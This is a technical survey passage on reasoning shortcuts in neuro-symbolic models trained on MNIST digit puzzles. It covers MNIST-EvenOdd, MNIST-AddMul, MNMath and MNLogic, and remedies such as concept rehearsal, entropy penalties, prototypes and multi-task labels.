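The odd sums work in the same way. They require *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>5</sub> = 6, *c*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>7</sub> = 10, *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>9</sub> = 10 and *c*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>9</sub> = 12, which gives

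$$(c_1, c_3, c_5, c_7, c_9) = (1+s,\; 3+s,\; 5-s,\; 7-s,\; 9-s),$$

where *s* can again be anything from 0 to 5. The table lists all the solutions.

| Shift (*t* or *s*) | Values assigned to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Values assigned to 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (intended) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
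| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

With *t* = 1, the classifier reads every even digit as an odd one. It reads both 4 and 6 as 5, so renaming the values afterwards couldn't correct these errors.

The two halves share no digits, so any even solution can go with any odd one. That makes 36 mappings, of which 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues, who introduced this version of the puzzle in their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, counted seven solutions for each half and therefore 49 mappings. Of the ten possible values for the digit 8, they excluded 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is possible, because it belongs to the solution *t* = 5. The values 2 and 9 are impossible, because reading an 8 as 2 would require reading a 4 as 10, and reading an 8 as 9 would require reading a 0 as −1.

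Every training pair combines a small digit, from 0 to 4, with a large one, from 5 to 9. A shortcut adds an amount to the small digits and subtracts the same amount from the large digits of the same parity, so the two errors cancel in the sum.

Adding a single combination to the training data, such as 0 + 1 = 1, could remove all 35 shortcuts. The classifier would then need *t* + (1 + *s*) = 1, and since neither shift can be negative, both would have to be 0. Any pair with one even and one odd digit, both small or both large, would have the same effect. The puzzle's difficulty therefore depends on which pairs it leaves out, not just on how many (84).

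The same structure determines how well a test on unseen pairs can expose a shortcut. Such tests often pair an even digit with an odd one. If *t* and *s* differ, the model gets all of these sums wrong. If they are equal but not 0, the errors still cancel whenever one digit is small and the other large, as in 26 of the 50 mixed pairs. For example, a model with *t* = *s* = 5 would misread 0 as 5 and 7 as 2 but still get the correct sum of 7.

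### The continual-learning version

MNIST-EvenOdd developed from a puzzle for continual learning, in which a model trains on several tasks one after another and must still be able to do the earlier ones. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) asked whether a fixed rule such as addition would help a model keep those skills.

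In their puzzle MNAdd-Shortcut, the first task contains the four even sums above. The second contains all sums of two odd digits, including pairs of equal digits, so it determines the odd digits completely. The puzzle has five shortcuts, all in the even half.

DeepProbLog often learned the one with *t* = 5, which reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between handwritten fours and nines. Once the model reads a 4 as 9, the equations determine the other four values. All five values are odd, so a model that has read the even digits this way can go on to learn the odd digits correctly and still get every training sum right.

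Replay, a common defence against forgetting, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Dark experience replay, one of the strongest replay methods, also stores the model's earlier predictions and trains it to reproduce them. But replaying sums can't ensure that the model keeps classifying the digits correctly, because a shortcut can produce the right sums from the wrong digits.

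Marconato and colleagues therefore proposed concept rehearsal, in a method called COOL. It stores the probabilities that the model gave to each digit value after the previous task. For each stored example, the training objective then includes the penalty

$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde{q}\big) \;-\; \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first term measures how far the current digit probabilities have moved from the stored ones, $\tilde{q}$. The second penalises errors on the sum *y*. The weights *α* and *β* set the relative importance of the two terms. Preserving the digit probabilities is useful only if they were right to begin with, so COOL also needs some images labelled with their true digits.

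The table compares COOL with dark experience replay after both tasks. The last column gives accuracy on combinations not seen in training, which include mixed pairs and new even pairs.

| Method | Examples with annotated digits | Sums right | Digits right | Sums right on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark experience replay | 0% | 41.4% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| COOL | 0% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
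| Dark experience replay | 1% | 76.2% | 49.3% | 7.3% |
| COOL | 1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| Dark experience replay | 10% | 77.5% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| COOL | 10% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

With some annotation, dark experience replay got almost exactly half the digits right, as one would expect from a model that reads the odd digits correctly and the even ones through a shortcut. Increasing the annotation from 1% to 10% made no difference. The model could learn the right values during the first task, but training on the second changed them, and the replayed sums provided no training signal to restore them.

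COOL kept most of what it had learned from the annotation, and annotating 1% of the examples, about 30 per task, worked nearly as well as annotating 10%. But its sum accuracy on the two training tasks was lower than that of dark experience replay, so choosing by sum accuracy would have meant picking the method that got the digits wrong. Without annotation, rehearsal didn't help, and both methods' results varied widely between runs.

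Rehearsal helped even without annotated digits in MNAdd-Seq, a companion puzzle that has no shortcuts. The puzzle has nine tasks, starting with the sums 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17. COOL got 71.9% of the sums and 84.5% of the digits right, slightly more than dark experience replay, which got 68.3% and 81.3%. Its lead was much larger on the next task, before training on it. There its accuracy was on average 83 percentage points above an untrained model's, compared with 45 points for dark experience replay.

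The same experiment included a concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts first but passes them to a learned layer instead of a programmed rule. With COOL and 10% of the digits annotated, it got 78.1% of the digits right but only 38.0% of the sums. Its learned layer had forgotten how to add, which can't happen to DeepProbLog because its addition rule is fixed. A fixed rule therefore helps prevent forgetting, as long as the labels and the rule together determine the concepts.

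### What three methods learned from the 16 pairs

For the version with 16 pairs, Marconato and colleagues also restricted the odd half and trained on both halves at once, so forgetting was no longer a factor. The training set had 6,720 image pairs. They tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, each with a network that processed the two digits separately. The F1 scores below are percentages averaged over ten runs.

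| Method | F1 for sums | F1 for digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

These digit scores are far below the 10% accuracy of random guessing because a systematic shortcut misreads digits in whole groups. According to the equations, the classifier misreads all five even digits if *t* is not 0 and reads them all correctly if it is. The same holds for *s* and the five odd digits.

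The confusion matrices show which shortcuts the networks learned. In the runs with the most accurate sums, both DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three values for all ten digits. Only two of the 36 mappings do this, one with the values 2, 4 and 6 (*t* = 2, *s* = 3) and the other with 3, 5 and 7 (*t* = 3, *s* = 2). Both misread every digit. Training seems to favour the most extreme collapse the sums allow, perhaps because the network then has to sort the images into only three groups instead of ten.

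### Reconstruction, entropy and annotated digits

Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies, alone and in combination. Each adds a term to the training objective without changing the rule or adding new pairs. The equations show which of the 36 mappings each term can exclude.

Reconstruction requires a second network, the decoder, to redraw the images from the values the classifier assigns. The decoder also receives variables for handwriting style, since a digit's value doesn't determine its slant or thickness. If the decoder had to redraw each image from that image's value alone, no two digits could share a value. Only two mappings would then remain, the intended one and the one with *t* = *s* = 5. The second shifts every digit by five places, swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9.

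The decoder in the experiment redrew both digits together, which is a weaker requirement because two digits can share a value if each can be identified from its neighbour. With *t* = 4 and *s* = 0, for example, the classifier assigns 4 to both 0 and 8, but the decoder can tell them apart because 0 occurs only beside a 6, and 8 only beside a 2 or a 4. Four mappings meet this weaker requirement, including the intended one. The analysis also assumes that the style variables carry no information about the digit. If they do carry such information, the decoder can redraw the images even when the assigned values are useless.

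Entropy maximisation uses the same kind of penalty that Manhaeve and colleagues used to stop DeepProbLog from reading every image as 0. For two digits, the added term is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(C_1) + H(C_2)\big),$$

where *H*(*C*<sub>1</sub>) measures how evenly the model spreads its readings of the first digit over the ten values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *H*(*C*<sub>2</sub>) does the same for the second. Of the 36 mappings, the two that give every digit its own value have the highest entropy. They are again the intended mapping and the shift by five places, and since they have the same entropy, the penalty can't decide between them.

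The penalty doesn't fit this puzzle perfectly either. If the 16 pairs are equally common, the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 appear half as often as the others. A model that reads every digit correctly therefore uses the values unevenly, and the penalty pushes it slightly away from the right answer.

Concept supervision provides the true digits for some images. Marconato and colleagues labelled only fours and nines. Reading a 4 as 4 requires *t* = 0, and reading a 9 as 9 requires *s* = 0, so these labels exclude all 35 shortcuts. Labelling any other pair of one even and one odd digit would also exclude them.

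The experimental results differed from the theory, in which concept supervision is sufficient and the other two remedies are not. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for sums followed by the score for digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
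| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Supervision of 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and supervision | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and supervision | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Supervision alone barely helped DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. Once the objective includes the annotated digits, a shortcut no longer achieves the best possible score, but training still has to move the model from the shortcut to the intended mapping. In the DeepProbLog run that Marconato and colleagues examined, the network kept misreading even the fours and nines whose values it had been given. With Logic Tensor Networks, the supervision interfered with the original objective, so the researchers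 gave it a weight of only 0.01. They also chose the settings first by the accuracy of the sums, which doesn't favour models that read the digits correctly.

Supervision worked much better combined with entropy maximisation, probably because they address different failures. Entropy maximisation works against collapse, the main failure in the unassisted runs, but can't rule out the shift by five places. The annotated fours and nines rule out that shift but are too weak to reverse a collapse on their own. Adding reconstruction to the combination raised DeepProbLog's digit score from 88.0 to 96.2 but made no real difference to Logic Tensor Networks.

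The semantic loss never reached a digit score above 61.5, and scored only 47.2 with all three remedies combined. In this implementation, a small learned network computes the sum from the classifier's raw scores, and the rule acts only through a penalty. The model can therefore predict the sum without assigning digits that add up to it, which explains why its sums were always nearly perfect and its digits improved so little. With supervision alone, it learned to read fours and nines but misread the other digits, which fits its digit score of about 20.

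The choice of remedy depends on both the method and the puzzle, and even when there are no shortcuts, the model may not learn the intended mapping. Another possible remedy is to give the model a second label, such as the product of the digits.

### Models without explicit digits

An ordinary neural network predicts the sum directly, so it gives researchers no digit values to check. Bortolotti and colleagues met this problem in 2024, when they included MNIST-EvenOdd in their benchmark suite and compared five architectures. Two were neuro-symbolic, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The others were a concept bottleneck model, a plain neural network, and a model built on CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures.

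Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from the plain network and the CLIP model using TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV starts with a set of images that show a concept, such as a handwritten 4, and a set that don't. It records how strongly the units in one layer of the network respond to each image and fits a linear classifier to those responses to separate the two sets. The direction in which the classifier's score for "4" rises fastest represents the concept inside the network.

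This makes the last two models' concept scores noisier than the others'. The direction depends on the layer and on which random set of comparison images is used. Kim and colleagues recommended repeating the procedure many times and discarding concepts that gave inconsistent results. If a network processes both images together, its responses also mix information about the two digits.

A low score may mean that the network hasn't separated the digits, or only that a linear classifier couldn't find the separation. A high score is also ambiguous, because the linear classifier learns from labeled digits. Even on raw MNIST pixels, such a classifier gets about nine digits in ten right, so a high score may reflect the images more than what the network has learned. TCAV scores therefore can't be compared directly with DeepProbLog's digit scores, since DeepProbLog uses any digit it misreads in its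 own calculation.

### Anchoring each digit to an example

More recent remedies give the model at least one annotated image of each digit and build the classifier around these examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with prototypical networks, an existing technique for learning from very few examples. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that represents a point in space. The prototype of a digit is the average position of its annotated images. The model then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

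$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here *z* is the image's position and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the prototype of digit *c*. The closer an image is to a prototype, the more probable that digit is.

An invented example shows how this works against a shortcut. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 6, so the label is 10. The first image's squared distances from the prototypes of 4, 9 and 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The second image has the same squared distances from the prototypes of 6, 1 and 3. If all other prototypes are far away, only three pairs of nearby values add up to 10, namely 4 and 6, 9 and 1, and 7 and 3.

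| Reading | Probability before the sum | Share after the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (4,6) | 0.498 | 87.9% |
| (9,1) | 0.067 | 11.9% |
| (7,3) | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Training on the sum reinforces whichever pair of digits the network already rates most likely. The prototypes make that the correct pair, whereas an ordinary network could just as easily start by rating (9,1) most likely.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the technique with one annotated image per digit. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks first on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies, then on the sums. The table shows the percentage of digits each model classified correctly.

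| Method | No annotated images | Ordinary network, trained first on annotated images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| Semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |

In the middle column, ten annotated images help, but how a model uses them also matters. An ordinary network can move away from what it first learned because the later training on sums doesn't use the examples, whereas a prototypical network bases every prediction on the distance to them. Results for ordinary networks also varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, compared with three points or less for prototypical networks.

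Andolfi and Giunchiglia also repeated the 2023 experiments with reconstruction, entropy maximisation and concept supervision, and found the same general pattern. With all three remedies, the F1 score for digits was 98 for DeepProbLog and 95 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 35 for the semantic loss. Prototypes achieved 98 with the semantic loss. Most of the unsuccessful combinations had a collapse score of about 0.70, the score of a model that uses three of ten values, so the collapse to three values was not limited to the original runs.

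Prototypes also needed far less annotation, just ten images. For concept supervision, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated every 4 and every 9 in the training set. That is about 3,360 images if the pairs are equally common, since half of the 16 pairs contain one of these digits.

They support these results with a proof that one annotated image per digit excludes as many shortcuts as annotating all images of those digits. The proof assumes that the network already places all images of a digit closest to the same prototype, and images of different digits closest to different prototypes. This assumption is strong because a collapsed network violates it. The proof shows that the annotated images are enough to name groups of digits that the network has already separated, but the evidence that training will separate them comes from the experiments.

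### Soft-PNet

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) introduced Soft-PNet, which combines prototypes with a search over possible readings. The system stores all 100 ordered pairs of digits with their sums. For each training example, it retrieves pairs with the right sum and scores them by their distance from the prototypes. It also tries random replacements and usually keeps those that score better. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it then trains the network on the highest-scoring pair as if that were the true reading.

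This procedure resembles abductive learning, except that the prototypes guide the choice of reading from the start. The rule only determines which pairs belong in the store, so it does not have to be converted into a formula that a network can train through. The search is very small for MNIST-EvenOdd, where the sums 6 and 12 each have seven possible readings and the sum 10 has nine.

Galván-López and colleagues tested four systems on pairs of one even and one odd digit, and withheld all such pairs from training. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

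| System | Annotated images per digit | Digits right | Sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with one candidate | 0 | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 5.1% ± 4.7 |
| Search with several candidates | 0 | 26.6% ± 10.6 | 4.0% ± 4.8 |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | 1 | 85.4% ± 17.2 | 73.8% ± 29.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 1 | 96.4% ± 6.3 | 93.0% ± 12.2 |

The rise from 27% to 96% overstates the benefit of the new search procedure. The systems in the first two rows had no annotated images and used a different, older type of network. Without prototypes, considering several candidates instead of one made no difference, so the lack of this search clearly did not cause their low accuracy. The third row is a fairer comparison. Soft-PNet's advantage there is 11 percentage points, and both systems' results vary considerably between runs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had also reported 98% digit accuracy for prototypes with the semantic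 loss, well above the 85% in this comparison. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on details of training.

If errors on the two digits are independent, a digit accuracy of 96.4% should give a sum accuracy of about 93%, which is what Galván-López and colleagues found. Soft-PNet's correct sums on these unseen pairs therefore seem to come from correctly classified digits rather than from errors that cancel.

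### What the annotated images concede

Prototype methods solve MNIST-EvenOdd by dropping its original condition that the model learn the digits from the sums alone. They use one labeled image of each digit, so a person has already specified what each symbol stands for. The training sums then help the network extend those meanings to thousands of other images, but it no longer has to discover the meanings itself.

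This is more help than the puzzle requires, because the equations determine both *t* and *s* from one annotated even digit and one annotated odd digit. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left some digits without any annotated image, they placed the missing prototypes at random near the average of the known ones. Two or four annotated images still reduced shortcuts, but accuracy improved as they annotated more digits. The images beyond the two that are logically needed therefore seem to help with training.

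Because 36 mappings fit the 16 training pairs equally well, the model needs information beyond those pairs to identify the intended mapping. An annotated digit can provide this information. Adding images of a 0 and a 1 with the label 1 would also leave only the intended mapping, and the model would still learn from sums alone. Prototypes are most useful when nobody can collect the missing combinations, or when training keeps collapsing even though the labels determine the digits.

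## Several equations over the same digits

A second question about the same digits can remove shortcuts without new images or annotated digits. If a model must give the product of two digits as well as their sum, a misreading goes uncorrected only if it gets both answers right, and far fewer misreadings do. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training one model on several tasks at once, called multi-task learning, acts like a logical "and" of the tasks' rules.

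The training objective is the average of the losses on the separate tasks. The intended mapping brings every one of these losses to its minimum, so any other mapping that reaches the lowest average must do the same. A mapping *α* therefore fits only if

$$\beta_t(\alpha(g)) = \beta_t(g) \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ and every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

One can list the mappings that fit each task and keep only those on every list. A new question about the same pairs can shorten the final list but never lengthen it. This is true even for a joint extractor, but new training pairs give it more combinations to misread.

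A programmer could also try to remove shortcuts by adding constraints to the rule. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that this isn't possible for addition, because a changed rule would no longer be addition. Asking a second question about the same digits doesn't change the rule.

### MNIST-AddMul

Marconato and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a puzzle called MNIST-AddMul. It has only four digits and three training pairs:

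| Pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 0 |
| (1,3) | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a shared classifier trains on the sums alone. To get the sum 1, it must read 0 and 1 as 0 and 1, in one order or the other. If it reads them correctly, the other two sums force it to read 2 and 3 correctly as well. If it swaps them, it must read 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The sums therefore allow one shortcut, which misreads all four digits:

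0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 1, 3 → 4

The products allow more mappings. The values for 1 and 3 must multiply to 3, so they are 1 and 3 in either order. Since neither is 0, the classifier has to read 0 as 0 to get the product of (0,1) right. The product of (0,2) is then 0 whatever the value for 2. The two orders for 1 and 3 and the ten possible values for 2 give 20 mappings, of which 19 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues count eight, which would be correct if the only values were 0 to 3, but their classifier has ten outputs.

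Only the intended mapping appears in both lists. The shortcut for sums maps the pair (0,2) to (1,1), which gives a product of 1 instead of 0, and maps (1,3) to (0,4), which gives a product of 0 instead of 3.

The table shows the F1 score for the labels followed by the score for the digits, averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
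| Sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

With sums alone, two mappings fit the labels equally well, but the models almost never read a digit correctly. If each run had learned one of the two mappings at random, about half would have learned the intended one. The shortcut may be easier to learn because it gives zeros and twos the same value, so the network can get the sum of (0,2) right before it can tell the two digits apart. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks didn't fit the sums perfectly either. Their label scores are close to two-thirds, which suggests they typically got two of the three sums right.

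With products alone, the main problem is the digit 2. It occurs only beside a 0, so once the model recognises zeros, any value for the 2 gives the correct product. In the runs that Marconato and colleagues examined, models trained with the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks never classified a 2 correctly, and DeepProbLog classified only the zeros correctly. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* also reports misreadings where the product was 0, but they were rare because every digit in that experiment also occurred beside digits other than 0.

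With both labels, all three methods learned the digits almost perfectly. In MNIST-EvenOdd, by contrast, DeepProbLog's digit score stayed at 0.1, even though annotating the fours and nines also left only the intended mapping. One difference is that the sum shortcut in MNIST-AddMul gives the wrong product on two of the three training pairs, so training penalises it often. MNIST-AddMul is also much smaller, with four digits to learn instead of ten.

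### The swap that preserves sum and product

A sum and a product don't always identify the digits. Two numbers with the sum *s* and the product *p* are the solutions of

$$x^2 - s x + p = 0.$$

If two images show a 4 and a 5, their labels are the sum, 9, and the product, 20. Only 4 and 5 satisfy both, so the model has to read one image as 4 and the other as 5. But neither label depends on the order of the digits, so the model can read them the wrong way round.

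This is why four mappings remain in the worked example with (4,5) and (2,3) when the labels include the product: the intended one, one that swaps 4 and 5, one that swaps 2 and 3, and one that swaps both pairs.

Marconato and colleagues overlook these swaps when they conclude in the 2026 overview that the product removes every shortcut. The extractor in their example can learn either swap even though it processes each image separately.

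MNIST-AddMul avoids the problem because its pairs overlap. The digit 0 occurs with both 1 and 2. The labels for (0,1) require the model to read 0 as either 0 or 1, and those for (0,2) require either 0 or 2, so it must read 0 as 0. The readings of 1, 2 and 3 then follow.

The same argument works for any set of pairs that a shared classifier is trained on with both labels. Two digits in a pair can be swapped only if they occur in no other pair. If there are *n* such isolated pairs of different digits, 2<sup>*n*</sup> mappings fit the labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* represents the equations as a graph, with a line between any two digits that occur in the same equation. In MNIST-AddMul, the lines form a single chain, 2–0–1–3. The pairs (4,5) and (2,3) form two separate pieces, and the digits within each piece can be swapped independently of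 the other.

A connected graph isn't enough to determine the digits' values if the only labels are sums. The five even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd form the chain 0–6–4–8–2, yet the sums still allow six ways to assign values to them. Labelling the same 16 pairs with products as well would leave only the intended mapping, because the even and odd digits each form a chain of more than two digits. Marconato and colleagues didn't test this combination, so it is unknown whether products would prevent the collapse to three values that they observed in training.

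### Breaking the tie

Adding a pair that connects the two pieces can rule out the swaps. If (5,3) is in the training data with the sum 8 and the product 15, the model has to read 5 as either 5 or 3. The labels for (4,5) already require it to read 5 as either 4 or 5, so only 5 is possible. For the same reason it must read 3 as 3, and the readings of 4 and 2 follow. This pair removes all three remaining shortcuts. Without the product labels, it would still leave six mappings.

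The choice of pair matters less when the labels give both the sum and the product than when they give only the sum. Including the pair (4,3) with only its sum, 7, wouldn't rule out the mapping that makes both swaps, because 5 + 2 is also 7. Including the product would rule it out, because 4 × 3 is 12 and 5 × 2 is 10.

Another way is to ask a question whose answer depends on the digits' order. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider asking whether the first digit is greater than the second, using the pairs (4,5) and (3,2). They recommend the product instead, because the comparison still allows shortcuts, such as reading (4,5) as (3,6) and (3,2) as (4,1). The table shows how many readings fit each pair and how many mappings fit both.

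| Labels | Readings of (4,5) | Readings of (3,2) | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum and comparison | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product is more informative than the comparison, but it stays the same when the digits are swapped. The comparison rules out those swaps, so the two questions work best together. Asking for the first digit minus the second would do as well as asking both. If the sum is *s* and this difference is *d*, the first digit must be (*s* + *d*)/2.

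Order matters even more for a joint extractor, which can swap two digits in one pair without swapping them elsewhere. Suppose it trains on the sum and product of all 100 ordered pairs. It can read each of the 90 pairs of different digits in either order, so 2<sup>90</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, mappings fit, compared with 4.7 × 10<sup>78</sup> for the sums alone. Overlapping pairs can't reduce the number further, but an order-sensitive label can. Song and Hoehndorf similarly concluded that priors help only if they resolve an ambiguity that the labels leave open.

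The main drawback of multi-task learning is that someone has to supply the extra labels. In a digit puzzle this takes no extra annotation, because the experimenter knows the digits and can calculate any label from them. In other tasks, a suitable second question may be hard to find or take a lot of work to answer. The 2026 overview lists multi-task learning as effective for MNIST arithmetic but untested on the other three groups of tasks it compares.

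*Constraint-Based Analysis* describes a program that partly automates the search for extra conditions. It looks for alternative mappings and adds constraints, such as fixing the value of one digit, until no alternatives remain. It needs at most as many steps as there are shortcuts. Finding the smallest set of constraints to add is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### MNMath

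Bortolotti and colleagues generalised these puzzles in their 2024 benchmark suite with MNMath, in which the label is the result of a whole system of equations. The input is a row of MNIST digits joined into one image. In their example there are four digits, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>4</sub>, and two equations:

$$y_1 = 2c_1 + c_2, \qquad y_2 = c_3 + c_4.$$

The digits (2,2,3,4) have the label (6,7). These equations apply to different images, unlike the sum and product in MNIST-AddMul. They can still constrain the same digits, because a shared classifier has to read a 3 the same way in every position.

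The coefficient 2 breaks the symmetry between the first two positions. Exchanging a 3 and a 4 leaves 3 + 4 unchanged, but it changes 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. Exchanging any two different digits changes the value of 2*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>.

Breaking the symmetry isn't enough to identify the digits. The result 10 could also come from (1,8), (2,6), (4,2) or (5,0). With binary digits, 2*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> gives a different result for each of the four combinations, as Marconato and colleagues note in their overview. With the digits 0 to 9, the coefficient would have to be at least 10 to give each combination a different result. It is 10 when two digits are written side by side as one number.

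Suppose (2,2,3,4) is the only combination in the training data. A shared classifier must read 2 as 2, because the first equation requires three times its value to be 6. The values for 3 and 4 only have to add up to 7, and eight ordered pairs of digits do. One pair is correct and the other seven are shortcuts, including the swap of 3 and 4 that Bortolotti and colleagues mention.

Adding the combination (3,4,2,2), with the label (10,4), removes all seven. The same two digits now appear in both equations, so their values must satisfy

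$$2\alpha(3) + \alpha(4) = 10, \qquad \alpha(3) + \alpha(4) = 7.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *α*(3) = 3, and therefore *α*(4) = 4. The rule hasn't changed, but the same digits now appear in the training data in positions with different coefficients.

For a joint extractor, the second combination is no help. The table counts its mappings only over the combinations that occur in training.

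| Training combinations | Shared classifier | Joint extractor |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,3,4) | 8 | 32 |
| (2,2,3,4) and (3,4,2,2) | 1 | 800 |

The two equations would identify the digits for a joint extractor only if both applied to the same two images. If the images (3,4) were labeled with both 2*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> = 10 and *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> = 7, only one reading would fit, even without any other training data.

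The MNMath generator lets users change the number of equations and the number of digits in each, and define other operations. They can also set the sizes of the training, validation and test sets and create out-of-distribution tests. For example, a user could train a model on (2,2,3,4) and test it on (3,4,2,2). A model that had swapped 3 and 4 would answer 11 instead of 10 for the first equation.

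Bortolotti and colleagues introduced MNMath but did not include it in their main experiments, which used MNIST-EvenOdd as the arithmetic task. There also appear to be no published measurements of concept accuracy on MNMath from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unclear how often trained networks learn the shortcuts that a given system of equations allows, or whether they reliably learn the digits when the system allows no shortcuts.

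## Logical formulas over zeros and ones

MNLogic generates logic puzzles from handwritten zeros and ones, which stand for false and true. The model receives a row of these digits, and the label is true or false depending on whether a given logical formula holds for them. A true-or-false answer gives much less information about the images than the sum of two digits, which can take 19 values, each excluding most of the possible readings.

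MNLogic and MNMath belong to *rsbench*, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. The suite has five families of tasks, ranging from arithmetic and logic to driving scenes, and gives the rule for each in formal notation. It also includes measures of concept quality, code for training several kinds of model, and countrss, a program that counts a puzzle's shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it.

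### Setting up a puzzle

An MNLogic input consists of *k* MNIST images side by side, where the user chooses *k*. By default, the label is the XOR of all the bits, which is true when an odd number of them are 1. Users can supply any other formula or have the generator write a random one in conjunctive normal form. A formula in this form is an "and" of several clauses, and each clause is an "or" of bits or their negations. An example with three bits is

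$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3).$$

The images (1,0,1) make both clauses true, so their label is 1. The images (0,1,0) make the first clause false, so their label is 0.

For random formulas, the user sets the number of bits, the number of clauses and the length of each clause. The generator avoids clauses that are always true or always false, but the resulting formula can still be useless as a puzzle. For example, each of the four two-bit clauses possible with *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, such as *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>2</sub>, can be true or false, but no combination of bits satisfies all four. Every label would then be 0, and a model would get them all right however it read the images.

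As with MNMath, users choose the sizes of the data sets. The accompanying code can reveal the true bits for a chosen share of the examples.

### Why XOR depends on the number of bits

The XOR of several random bits gives no information about any one of them, since each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the label. With two bits, the label is 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). A joint extractor can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the same label, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts.

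A shared classifier has only four possible mappings. It can read both digits correctly, exchange them, read every image as 0, or read every image as 1. The last two fail because they always produce the label 0. Exchanging the digits misreads every image but still produces the correct labels, because two bits that differ still differ after both flip. It is therefore the only shortcut available to a shared classifier.

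With three bits, this shortcut disappears. Flipping all three turns one 1 into two and three into none, so an odd number of ones always becomes even and the label is wrong. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that two combinations are enough to identify the digits. If ⊕ stands for XOR, (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) require

$$\alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(0) = 0, \qquad \alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(1) = 1.$$

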